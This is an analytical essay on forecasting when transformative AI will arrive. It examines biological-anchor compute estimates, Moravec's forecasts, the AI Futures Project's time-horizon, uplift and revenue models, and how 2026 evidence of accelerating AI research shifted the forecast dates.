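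He illustrates this with a joke law, under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. If the smartest person has an IQ of 190, the danger begins in 15 years if the threshold is 200 today, and in 75 years if it is 240. Someone who doesn't know the gap between the threshold and the highest IQ can't date the event, even if the trend is perfectly reliable.

The argument for an earlier date, rather than just a less certain one, is that knowledge "is a ratchet that usually only turns one way". Suppose a forecaster bases her estimate on the known method that needs the least compute. Researchers in 2040 will still know that method, along with any they have discovered since, and they will use whichever needs the least. The compute required can therefore fall but not rise, so her estimate is probably too high, even though nobody can name the new method or say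 when it will come.

The ratchet by itself supports an earlier date only if the known method would succeed with roughly the estimated compute, which Yudkowsky doubted. He suspected that a GPT-style network scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. In that case the true requirement could be higher than Cotra's estimate. The dialogue's Open Philanthropy character points out this tension, and Yudkowsky grants that the objection has some merit. He then separates his claim that the biological estimate is very weak evidence about the date from his claim that Cotra's dates are too late, which rests on his own view of AI instead.

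### Does algorithmic progress already cover new methods?

One reply is that Cotra's model already includes new methods, because it halves the compute requirement every two to three years. In *Biological Anchors* (2022), Alexander explains why that halving might cover them. With unlimited computation, a programmer could already play Go by searching every possible game, or rerun evolution until something intelligent appeared. On this view, a new method does with far less computation what an older one could have done with an absurd amount, and the rate of algorithmic progress measures that reduction.

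Yudkowsky checked the rate against the past. If the compute requirement halves every two to three years, older methods should match newer results with only moderately more computation. He also hinted that such an adjustable number had helped produce the model's conventional estimate of thirty years.

| Result | Methods allowed | Extra computation implied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's performance | Those known before the transformer | About 2x |
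| Go at a professional level | Those of 2006 | 8x to 16x |
| Any deep learning result of 2021 | Those of 2006 | About 50x |

He found these figures absurdly low. Researchers in 2006 could hardly have built AlphaGo even with sixteen times the computation. They were only starting to train networks of more than a few layers, and they had no standard way to get better results from much more computation. The winning 2007 entry in the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar machine-learning contest, averaged the predictions of 107 models because its makers couldn't get the same benefit from one larger model.

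Gundlach and colleagues estimated the transformer's advantage at 29x in small experiments and, by extrapolation, 352x at the scale of 2023. GPT-2 lies between those scales, so the true figure for it is probably well above 2x. At 3.6x growth a year, the difference amounts to two to four years, a serious error that a better rate could fix.

A comparison of chess programs suggests a deeper problem. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who had advised Cotra, reported that a modern program could have won the 1995 computer championship with about 50 times less computation than the winner used. That is an improvement of 1.2x a year over twenty years, close to Cotra's 1.3x. But he added that the algorithms of 1995 basically can't reach the standard of 2015, however much computation they get. The measured rate of progress is therefore modest if the target is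 a level of play that programs had already reached, but has no upper limit if they hadn't reached it. Nobody has reached TAI, so the backtests seem fair on this point.

Cotra answered them in another comment by explaining her definition. The requirement in a given year is what a team about the size of AlphaGo's would spend on computation if it had practically unlimited money and two to five years to work. Such a team would discover new methods along the way, so a test of the model should not assume that methods stayed as they were in 2006. She thought a team like this could have reached AlphaGo's level several years early with significantly more computation, but she wasn't sure how much more. Her definition makes the model more reasonable but nearly impossible to check against history. Because her requirement already includes a few years of future discoveries, a forecaster who lowers it for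 unknown methods should not count those discoveries again.

Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, replied that new methods mostly appear because the computation to develop them has become available. Mark Xu added that each algorithm keeps improving only over a limited range of computation, and that new algorithms mainly extend that range. If they are right, researchers need new methods just to keep the trend going, so expecting such methods is no reason to expect progress faster than the trend. Vanessa Kosoy, also commenting, asked why the relation between computation and performance should stay the same across very different algorithms. Nobody gave her a convincing answer, and evidence from the years since 2020 can't provide one, because the leading labs have stayed with deep learning.

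### Moravec's forecasts and the evolution estimate

Yudkowsky supports his case with two earlier forecasts that used biology. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated from the workings of the retina that the brain performs 10^13 operations per second. In Yudkowsky's telling, Moravec expected supercomputers of that speed by 2010 and strong AI at about the same time. The supercomputers came several years early, but strong AI had not arrived by 2010.

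Christiano and other commenters thought this unfair to Moravec. They quoted a passage from the book in which the necessary hardware costs $10 million shortly before 2010 and $1,000 by 2030, and a heading that puts human equivalence 40 years away. Their reading fits Moravec's own accounts of how his forecasts changed, in the preface to his next book (Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*) and in a later short memoir (Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*).

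| Forecast made | Operations per second | Machine | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 10^12 | A crash programme costing billions of dollars | About 1988 |
| About 1980 | 10^12 | A supercomputer | About 2000 |
| 1988 | 10^13 | A $10 million supercomputer | Before 2010 |
| 1988 | 10^13 | A $10,000 personal computer | 2020 to 2030 |
| 1998 | 10^14 | A $1,000 personal computer | 2030 to 2040 |

Moravec's next book, *Robot* (1999), gives 2040 for human-level machines, thirty years later than his earlier date. Most of the difference comes from asking when a $1,000 machine will reach human level instead of a $10 million one, not from a failed forecast. In the 1988 passage, hardware takes twenty years to get from the higher price to the lower. That is a tenfold drop in price every five years, so his tenfold increase in the estimate of how much computation a humanlike machine needs should add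 only another five.

A weaker form of Yudkowsky's criticism still holds. Supercomputers passed 10^13 operations per second in the early 2000s, by Moravec's account, and nobody built a humanlike machine with them. Moravec notes that roboticists had no access to those computers. But he also left out the computation needed for training, which Cotra estimates is enormous. Yudkowsky replies that Moravec could hardly have known. In 1988 programmers wrote a chess program and ran it. A separate training phase that takes millions of times more computation than running the program became normal only with deep learning.

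This history is awkward for the ratchet argument, which in 1988 would have implied that engineers would improve on biology and that AI would therefore come before 2010. Yudkowsky raises this objection in the dialogue and admits that it has some weight. As a teenager he had hoped AI would arrive in 2005. *Biological Anchors* draws the natural conclusion that Moravec's date was too early, so his failed forecast is poor evidence that Cotra's date is too late.

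The other forecast erred in the opposite direction. Around 2006, somebody online added up the computation done by all the brains in evolutionary history, arrived at about 10^43 operations (Cotra's version is 10^41), and concluded that human-level AI was a long way off. Yudkowsky, who gives the 10^43 figure from memory, thought it ridiculously high even then, because the only advantage of rerunning evolution was that it required no idea of how a mind works. Gradient descent, which trains a network by repeatedly adjusting its parameters to reduce its errors, later offered a method that by his estimate needs ten orders of magnitude less computation. The 10^43 figure was a poor best guess, but it may still be a valid upper limit, since nothing since 2006 has shown that so many operations would be too few.

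The ratchet worked for the evolution estimate but not for Moravec's because only the evolution estimate covered a procedure that might produce a mind. Later discoveries can replace such a procedure with one that needs less compute. Moravec estimated the compute needed to run a finished mind, not to make one, and his figure could easily be too low. Cotra's horizon anchors are closer to the evolution estimate, since they describe a training run from start to finish. But her figures for network size and horizon length are guesses, and a guess that is too low can cancel any later reduction in compute.

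### When does a new quantity repair the method?

The 2006 estimate used the computation of all evolution instead of that of one brain, and Cotra gave most weight to the computation needed to train a brain-sized network. Yudkowsky accepts that correcting a single mistake sometimes rescues an argument, but he thinks it can't rescue these forecasts, because they all compare a resource that brains and computers use in completely different ways. For example, a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year in which computers can draw 20 watts.

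*Biological Anchors* quotes Karnofsky's answer. He would be interested in a forecast based on power consumption if AI performance rose systematically with the power used, if computers were only now approaching the brain's consumption, and if AI had shown insect-like abilities at about an insect's level of power. He thinks computation does have properties like these.

His answer suggests that any replacement quantity should predict something other than the distant date, preferably something the forecaster can check soon. Forecasters could have tested Moravec's approach this way in 1988. As Yudkowsky points out, if computing power were enough, the supercomputers of the time should have come closer to the vision and agility of spiders. The computation needed for training helps to explain why they didn't, and AI performance has since improved fairly predictably as labs increased training computation.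 Replacing the computation needed to run a mind with the computation needed to train one was therefore a genuine improvement.

The assumption that a network must be about as large as a brain has much less support. Cotra compared DeepMind's StarCraft program with a honeybee, which uses about as much computation, and judged them about equally impressive. Alexander couldn't see what the comparison meant. Choosing another number from neuroscience after a missed date, without a prediction that would test it, repeats the old mistake.

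### Bounding the date

Karnofsky defends Cotra's method while granting much of this. Climate modellers try to include every major influence on temperature. Cotra's framework, as Karnofsky concedes, leaves out factors that are identifiable today and almost certain to matter, so he doesn't use it to pinpoint the most likely year. He uses it to bound the date. If researchers find nothing better, they can still fall back on the giant training run once it becomes affordable:

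P(TAI by year Y) ≥ P(the known method works) × P(it is affordable by year Y, if it works)

The inequality assumes that somebody pays for the training run. Unknown methods can only raise the left side, so they strengthen the bound, but they would make a forecast of a specific date wrong. This answers most of Yudkowsky's complaint that developers won't build AI the way Cotra describes.

The bounds are loose, though. Karnofsky says which probabilities he could sympathise with, besides giving his own.

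| TAI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he finds defensible |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | Two in three | One in three to 90% |

The defensible odds of transformative AI by 2060 range from 1:3 to 3:1, a factor of nine. A forecaster could revise her probability substantially because of unknown methods and stay within this range. Karnofsky saw no particular reason to expect a completely different paradigm within 15 years.

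The bound also depends on the known method working at all. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, imagines that computers became a trillion times faster in 2016. Five years later, DeepMind and OpenAI would have trained their largest systems with 10^35 operations instead of 10^23. He asks how likely it is that they would have built TAI with the ideas of the time.

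Kokotajlo thought it probable, and in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay he put Cotra's answer at 50%. He asked doubters to name the obstacle that would remain, a question they can answer without a theory of the brain. Kokotajlo also said he ignored the six anchors when using Cotra's model and entered his own distribution for the compute requirement, which the anchors had only informed. A compute-based forecast is still possible without the biological part of the method.

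The probability that 10^35 FLOP is enough affects the date because it must be spread across the twelve orders of magnitude above 2020's largest runs. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% and spreads it evenly, so that each order of magnitude gets 6.7%. If compute grows 3.6x a year, developers cover 5.6 orders of magnitude by 2030, which gives a 37% chance of TAI by then. Starting with 50% instead would give 23%.

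But confidence about 10^35 FLOP doesn't justify confidence about 10^28. If the forecaster thinks the imagined systems would need nearly the full trillionfold increase, she could put all 80% in the last two orders of magnitude, and her probability would stay at zero until 2038. Cotra's 2020 model gave only 8% by 2030, partly because she put much of her probability near the top of the range. The thought experiment is a good way to find out whether two forecasters disagree about current methods, but it doesn't determine how to spread probability across the range.

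### Counting a foreseeable correction now

In 2026, Alexander concluded on Astral Codex Ten that the paradigm change Yudkowsky expected had not happened. The nearest candidate was test-time compute, which lets a model calculate for longer before answering, but Alexander thought it too small to qualify. He still judged Yudkowsky's reasoning for a date before 2050 "basically on the mark". Yudkowsky had reasoned that either deep learning would pay off quickly or researchers would find something better while they waited, and it turned out to be deep learning.

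That verdict compares one forecast with later forecasts, since TAI hasn't arrived. It also gives Yudkowsky too little credit for identifying which input to distrust. He wrote that even a modest advance within deep learning would overturn Cotra's calculation if it cut the compute required by more than half in two years. At the measured rate of 3x a year, the requirement falls to a ninth in that time. But the verdict gives him too much credit for wanting to discard the whole model, since correcting its growth rates was enough to bring the date close to current estimates.

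The either-or argument also has a third possible outcome, in which deep learning stalls and nothing replaces it in time. Suppose a forecaster gives deep learning a 50% chance of producing TAI by 2050, and thinks that if it fails, a new method has a 20% chance of producing TAI by then. Her total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 60%. Unknown methods add ten percentage points, and the remaining 40% is the chance that neither works by 2050.

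Under the zero-expectation rule, she should include those ten points now. Yudkowsky applies the rule to himself when he says that if he had expected an argument to change his mind, he would have changed it already.

The rule also requires a forecaster who raised her probability to allow for future methods to lower it if none appears. Yudkowsky counts two changes of paradigm, from programmed search to learning from data and then to training huge networks. Two changes in the 33 years between *Mind Children* and his essay is a rate of about 6% a year. Suppose that in 2020 she gave TAI by 2040 a 60% chance with another such change and 35% without one. The chance of at least one change in twenty years is 1 − 0.94^20, or 71%, so her forecast is 53%. After six years without one, the chance of a change in the remaining fourteen is 58%, and her forecast should have dropped to 49%. Other evidence may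 have raised it by much more, but she should still make this reduction.

The 6% may well be too high. In the reply quoted in *Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky suspects that paradigms changed more often before 2012 because the field was making less progress. But AI systems that do research could make paradigm changes more frequent again.

Unknown methods also matter less as the expected arrival date of the known method approaches, because less time remains for a new one to appear. In 2020, a forecaster with twelve orders of magnitude to cover at 3.6x a year expected to wait until 2042. At 6% a year, the chance of a new paradigm in that time was 74%. At the measured 10.7x, the wait ends around 2032, which from 2026 leaves six years and a 31% chance. Even 31% overstates the effect on the date, because a new paradigm takes time to mature. Deep learning took about ten years to get from the 2006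 work that Yudkowsky treats as its beginning to AlphaGo.

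## How should observed AI performance change the forecast?

Cotra's compute requirement was based on the brain and did not predict benchmark scores. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, avoids this problem by deriving the requirement from AI performance. Its forecasters look at how fast AI systems are improving at software work, judge how good the systems must become to replace the engineers who build them, and convert the remaining gap into effective compute.

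Their main milestone is the automated coder, an AI so good at coding that a leading lab would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. An automated coder wouldn't by itself make the economy grow ten times faster, so it is an earlier milestone than the one Cotra forecast.

### From a time horizon to a compute requirement

METR times skilled people on a set of software and research tasks and runs AI systems on the same tasks. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes at a given success rate. An AI with an 80% time horizon of one hour completes four in five tasks that take a person an hour.

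As Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain, the AI Futures Model originally used these horizons to set the effective compute needed for an automated coder. In outline, the forecaster has to:

1. take the best current horizon and the time it needs to double;
2. judge what horizon an automated coder would have;
3. count the doublings between the two, which is log2(required horizon / current horizon);
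4. convert the doublings into effective compute, using the growth of effective compute over the same period;
5. simulate when a lab will have that much, allowing for AI that speeds up research.

Suppose the best 80% horizon in April 2026 was one hour (a round number for illustration) and an automated coder needs a horizon of one work year, or 2,000 hours. Reaching that takes about 11 doublings, which at four months each would last 44 months, until late 2029. If effective compute grows at the measured 10.7x a year over that period, it rises 2.2-fold with each doubling of the horizon and about 5,800-fold in total. The compute requirement for an automated coder is then about 5,800 times the effective compute of the best AI of April 2026.

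Converting the horizon trend to compute matters if compute growth slows. At 3.6x a year, a 5,800-fold increase takes 6.8 years, but extending the horizon trend by calendar time would still give 3.7 years.

The next table repeats the calculation for other doubling times and required horizons. It gives the wait in years from April 2026.

| Required 80% horizon | Doublings | Every 4 months | Every 4.5 months | Every 5.5 months | Every 7 months |
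|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 8.0 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| 1 year | 11.0 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| 3 years | 12.6 | 4.2 | 4.7 | 5.8 | 7.3 |
| 10 years | 14.3 | 4.8 | 5.4 | 6.5 | 8.3 |

Shortening the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 moves the forecast between one and two years earlier. Lowering the required horizon from three years to one moves it six to eleven months earlier. The project's own dates are earlier than the resulting dates because, in its model, AI help shortens later doublings, which may also shorten for other reasons.

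### The 2025 model and a curve that reaches infinity

The project's first timelines model, published with *AI 2027*, forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, meaning an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal went through the model's roughly 300 lines of code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025).

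The simpler of the model's two methods started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. The forecasters gave about 40% to an exponential curve and about 40% to a "superexponential" one, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On that curve, n doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1 months

The result stays below 45 months however large n gets, so the horizon becomes infinite 45 months after the start, regardless of the starting horizon or the horizon a superhuman coder needs. The two main forecasters, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, disagreed widely about the required horizon, but their disagreement hardly mattered on this curve. The figures below exclude AI's help with research.

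| Start and required horizon | Doublings | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes to 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes to 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds to 1.5 months | 45.8 | 206 months | 45 months |

The last row comes from a Reddit user who ran the full simulation with the nanosecond start. The most likely date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

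The original simulation treated the 10% as certain, although changing it has a large effect. Reaching Lifland's threshold takes 51 months with 5% and 28 months with 15%. A graph that the project published beside the scenario used 15%, and Lifland agreed that the graph didn't represent the model.

The project's main argument for such a curve was that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks may take fewer new skills than going from one-hour tasks to one-week tasks. The critique calls this doubtful because today's systems learn from examples, and there are far more examples of short tasks. The project also argued that labs now release models sooner after training them, an argument Lifland later dropped. If older models waited longer for release, the improvement from old to new models took longer than the release dates suggest, which is a reason to think progress is slower.

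The "exponential" curve also accelerated, because the model added a research speedup to every curve. Extrapolated backwards, this speedup implied that progress was about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic himself thought AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3–30%.

The forecasters preferred their second method, which estimated the year when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, and then added the estimated time to close the remaining gaps. In the write-up, they fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores. The simulation used dates they had entered by hand instead of the fitted curve, though Lifland described those dates as "informed" by it.

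To show how little METR's eleven data points settle, the critique draws six curves that someone could defend.

| Curve | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027* superexponential, with research speedup | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–2025 rate | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gently accelerating, fitted to all the data | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
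| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that levels off at ten hours | Never | Never |

The earliest forecast dates for a superhuman coder have passed without one appearing. That counts against the top two curves, but it does little to show which of the middle three is right.

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding errors but kept their main conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They admitted that the exact superexponential function was fairly arbitrary. But they thought some acceleration was likely at long horizons, because going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks seems a much smaller step than going from one day to ten. They also thought that estimating an important effect by judgement was better than leaving it out for lack of data. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* partly agrees with them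 and finds that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data.

A plain exponential is also an assumption about the future, because it sets acceleration to zero. But the data did not support putting 40% weight on one particular superexponential curve, and new data could not have changed that quickly. The horizon on that curve is only 21% longer than on the exponential one after a year, but 1.8 times as long after 18 months and 3.7 times as long after two years. A faster doubling time in the first year or so would therefore barely favor either curve, with a likelihood ratio close to one.

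Lifland's updated model, released the same summer, treated the 10% as uncertain and moved the forecast about two years later, to a median of 2030 with his preferred method. The original model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but his own overall median was already 2030 because he had added time for unknown mistakes in the model. According to AI Futures Project, he now thinks 2030 looks more right.

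### What moved the dates in April 2026

The project replaced this model in December 2025 with the AI Futures Model, which follows the five steps above and forecasts a somewhat easier milestone, the automated coder. Three months later, in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They gave four reasons.

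| Reason | Kind of change |
|---|---|
| Switch to version 1.1 of METR's time-horizon measurements | Better measurement of a known trend |
| Results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | New evidence |
| Doubling time cut from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland) | Partly the first two reasons again, partly a new reading of old data |
| Required 80% horizon cut from three years to one (Kokotajlo only) | Judgement, after seeing Claude Opus 4.6 at work |

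The first three reasons largely overlap. The new measurements and the new models matter mainly because they shorten the estimated doubling time, so treating all three as independent evidence would count the same data twice.

In the simple extrapolation, Kokotajlo's old inputs give a wait of 69 months and his new ones give 44. Changing the doubling time first shortens the wait by 19 months, and then lowering the required horizon shortens it by another six. In the other order, lowering the required horizon shortens it by nine months and changing the doubling time by 16. His judgement about the required horizon therefore explains a quarter to a third of the shift, and the doubling time explains the rest.

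Lifland's forecast provides a rough check. The update reports no cut in his required horizon, yet his median moved by about as much as Kokotajlo's. His median was further away, so a given percentage change in the doubling time moved it more. The April revision would therefore have been substantial even without anyone's impressions of a coding agent.

Whether the remaining six to nine months of Kokotajlo's revision were justified depends on why Opus 4.6 seemed impressive. Nobody has seen an automated coder, so its horizon can't be measured yet. An impressive model can justify lowering the required horizon only if it is more useful than the forecaster expected from its measured horizon. If Opus 4.6 seemed impressive only because it could do longer tasks than earlier models, the trend already accounted for that. Kokotajlo could have avoided this ambiguity by writing down beforehand what a model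 with a given horizon should be able to do for a software team.

The project had some evidence beyond impressions that the agents were useful. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reached an annualized revenue of over $2.5 billion in early February, nine months after its release. This supports the view that the horizon understates the agents' value, but it doesn't show whether the required horizon is one year or three.

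### How far to trust a time horizon

METR's measurements also contain errors. In March 2026, METR corrected its modelling assumptions, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% reduction is about a third of a doubling. If it applied to every model, the trend would reach any given horizon nearly six weeks later, at four months per doubling. If it applied only to the newest models, the trend would also flatten. Six doublings in two years would become 5.7, the doubling time would rise from 4 months to 4.2, and the date for a one-year horizon would move almost four months later.

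METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. It published three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and called its June figures not robust. A horizon of one work year is 125 times the 16-hour limit, or about seven doublings beyond it, so METR can't yet check most of the extrapolation to an automated coder. The limit also affects the dispute over the superexponential curve, because the two curves separate clearly only once the 80% horizon reaches around ten hours, and the 50% horizon would be longer still.

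The forecast also depends heavily on the required success rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. This factor of four is two doublings, so with a doubling time of four months, confusing the two horizons shifts the forecast date by eight months. If the ratio between the horizons changes over time, the 50% trend will also give the wrong doubling time for an 80% requirement.

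The choice of tasks may matter even more. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt reports that the 50% horizon is around 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks. He had expected it to be about four times longer. On tasks picked at random from the work inside AI companies, the horizon seems to be a third to a half as long as on METR's tasks.

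| Tasks | Horizon relative to METR's | Shift at 4 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Easy and cheap to check | About 20x | 17 months earlier |
| The same, as Greenblatt had expected | About 4x | 8 months earlier |
| Random internal tasks at AI companies | 1/2 to 1/3 | 4 to 6 months later |

An automated coder has to do the whole job, so the bottom row is more relevant to the forecast. The top row still matters because labs may be able to turn much of their own work into tasks that a program can check. Greenblatt took his mistake as a reason to think that AI was further along, more useful at a given level of capability, and improving faster this year.

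Greenblatt's views have moved in both directions. In the comments on the April update, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a forecaster who appears to be Greenblatt first placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland. After checking his numbers, he moved to slightly later dates, close to Lifland's, which he attributed mostly to thinking more carefully. He added that his views weren't very stable. Nothing in the world had changed between the two comments, so this was a correction. A forecaster whose dates move when he rechecks his numbers can't infer much from a quarterly shift of a few months. Later in the year, he turned out to have underestimated how much AI would speed up progress. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that he had expected a speedup of 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026, and METR's later estimate was well above that.

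### Coding uplift and revenue

By August 2026 the project had lost some confidence in time horizons. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does, and forecasters still disagreed about acceleration. The August update added two other ways to set the compute requirement.

The project now gives most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading labs. An uplift of 1x means no help, so the forecasters assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

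months to wait = doubling time × log2((uplift of an automated coder − 1) / (uplift today − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a 2x uplift today, a five-month doubling time and a 20x uplift for an automated coder. The uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The other rows use other values from the same update.

| Inputs | Uplift today | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Date |
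|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 2x | 5 months | 20x | May 2028 |
| Growth rate from Anthropic's surveys | 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | November 2027 |
| Level from Anthropic's survey | 4x | 5 months | 20x | September 2027 |
| Requirement in the full model | 2x | 5 months | 32x | September 2028 |
| Lower bound on today's uplift | 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | Spring 2030 |

Raising the required uplift from 20x to 32x delays the forecast date by less than four months, which supports the project's claim that not knowing the required level is less of a problem when forecasting from uplift. The uncertainty now comes from estimates of today's uplift, the lowest and highest of which give dates two and a half years apart.

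Labs should be able to improve estimates of today's uplift by running experiments, but for now the data are poor. The lower bound comes from a METR study that found an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x. METR thinks these figures are too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The growth rate comes from Anthropic's staff, whose reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The 1.25x figure is a median among 30 heavy users of Claude Code, while the 4x figure is a geometric mean from a later survey, so part of the rise may come from asking different people and averaging differently. The estimated doubling time is still right if staff overstated uplift minus one by the same factor both times, but it is too short if they overstated it by a larger factor in the later survey.

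A reader of the August update raised the more basic problem that even a very large speedup for human engineers doesn't show that AI could do the work without them. If people still have to make one decision in every project, uplift can keep rising while the lab can't replace them. To address this, the full model assumes that AI eventually covers all coding tasks, with a parameter for how long the hardest ones take, but the uplift trend provides little evidence about that parameter.

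The second new anchor is the annual revenue of the leading AI company. It has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has been rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters fit a curve to this relationship, guess how much revenue would correspond to an automated coder, and use the curve to find the matching capability level. They expect revenue growth to slow from 10x a year to between 5x and 7x. At those rates, a tenfold error in the guess moves the forecast date by 14 to 17 months. Revenue is easy to measure and hard to fake, but it also depends on prices and on how much computation a company allocates to customers.

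All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as reason for more confidence. He said he had guessed the inputs without working out the results. But the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and Lifland had looked at the results of the simple uplift model before setting his own. The methods also rely on the same view of how quickly capability is rising, so if that view is wrong, all three will be wrong in the same direction. Their agreement is stronger evidence than one method alone would be, but much weaker than three independent estimates.

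The project also checks its forecasts by grading *AI 2027* itself. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. The scenario began in spring 2025 and had coding automated at the start of 2027. At 75% of that pace, coding would be automated in mid-2027 (2025.25 + 1.75/0.75), and at 60%, in early 2028. However, the measures behind the average vary widely. The newsletter Second Thoughts points out that uplift was only 17% of the prediction, while revenue was 80%. If overall progress ran at 17% of the scenario's pace, coding would be automated in 2035. (The project attributes the low uplift figure partly to having since lowered its estimate of uplift at the start of the scenario, and revenue has since overtaken the prediction.) Choosing which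 measures to average therefore requires judging which of them matter for automating code.

The August dates moved only slightly earlier. Brendan Halstead, who published his first forecast with this update, thought the model's 70% probability of an automated coder by January 2030 was too high and gave 60%. The team also clarified that its forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Some forecasters had already assumed this and others hadn't thought much about it, so small differences from earlier dates may reflect the wording of the question.

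### The November 2026 revision

Less than three months later, the forecast dates moved by years because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x). METR's overall estimate was about 2x, with anything from 1.3x to 3x plausible. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI.

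In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. (Adding 80% of the extra 0.9 to 1 gives about the same figure.) They then forecast when there would be a superhuman AI researcher, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029, and Lifland's median had been around 2030. Every author now thought it would probably happen in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

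| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Recent gains in research judgement, extended | July or September 2027 |
| Self-reported labour uplift, extended | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's record of how much research it automates, extended | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point, extended | July or December 2027 |
| August model, keeping only runs that match 1.7x | February 2027 |

In the last row, the August model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7x in November, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which were the team's most aggressive. The forecasters kept only the few simulated futures that matched the 1.7x figure. This is the correct way to update if the figure is known to be accurate. If it is an uncertain measurement, the forecaster also has to consider how likely such a report would be if the true figure were lower.

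Suppose, with invented numbers, that METR had an 80% chance of reporting an acceleration this large if it were real and a 15% chance if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is 5.3, so a forecaster who trusted the August model completely should have raised her probability of such an acceleration from 4% to only 18%, and still thought the report was probably too high. But the people who had just written the model knew it might be wrong. If she gave it half her confidence and the other half to a view on which such an acceleration had a 30% chance, she started at 17% and ended at 52%. Most of the revision then comes from having already doubted the model. Lifland and colleagues couldn't firmly conclude what had gone wrong in it, though they noted that conditioning on a 1.2x speedup in May as well as the 1.7x gave later dates.

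METR's evidence also has limits, which outsiders can't assess because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Greenblatt's factor of 20 shows how large the exaggeration could be. METR added that further automation could make its estimate too low. It gave almost no weight to staff reports of being up to 12 times as productive, because staff had put little effort into answering the informal polls and because speeding up one employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

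The index result can be applied directly to a compute-based forecast. Growth of 10.7x a year is 1.03 orders of magnitude a year, and a 1.9x acceleration raises that to 1.96, or about 90x a year. If 6.8 of Davidson's 13 orders of magnitude remained in 2026, they would take 3.5 years instead of 6.6, which moves the forecast date from about 2033 to the middle of 2029. The wait would be 5.1 years with an acceleration of 1.3x and 2.2 years with 3x. These estimates assume that other leading labs are like Anthropic, that the relationship between index points and effective compute hasn't changed, and that the rate of progress stays constant from here.

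Forecasters who expect the acceleration to compound get much earlier dates. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR but took no part in the study, calculates that naively extrapolating this compounding implies superintelligence within a year. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and suspects that some people are revising their forecasts too far, too fast.

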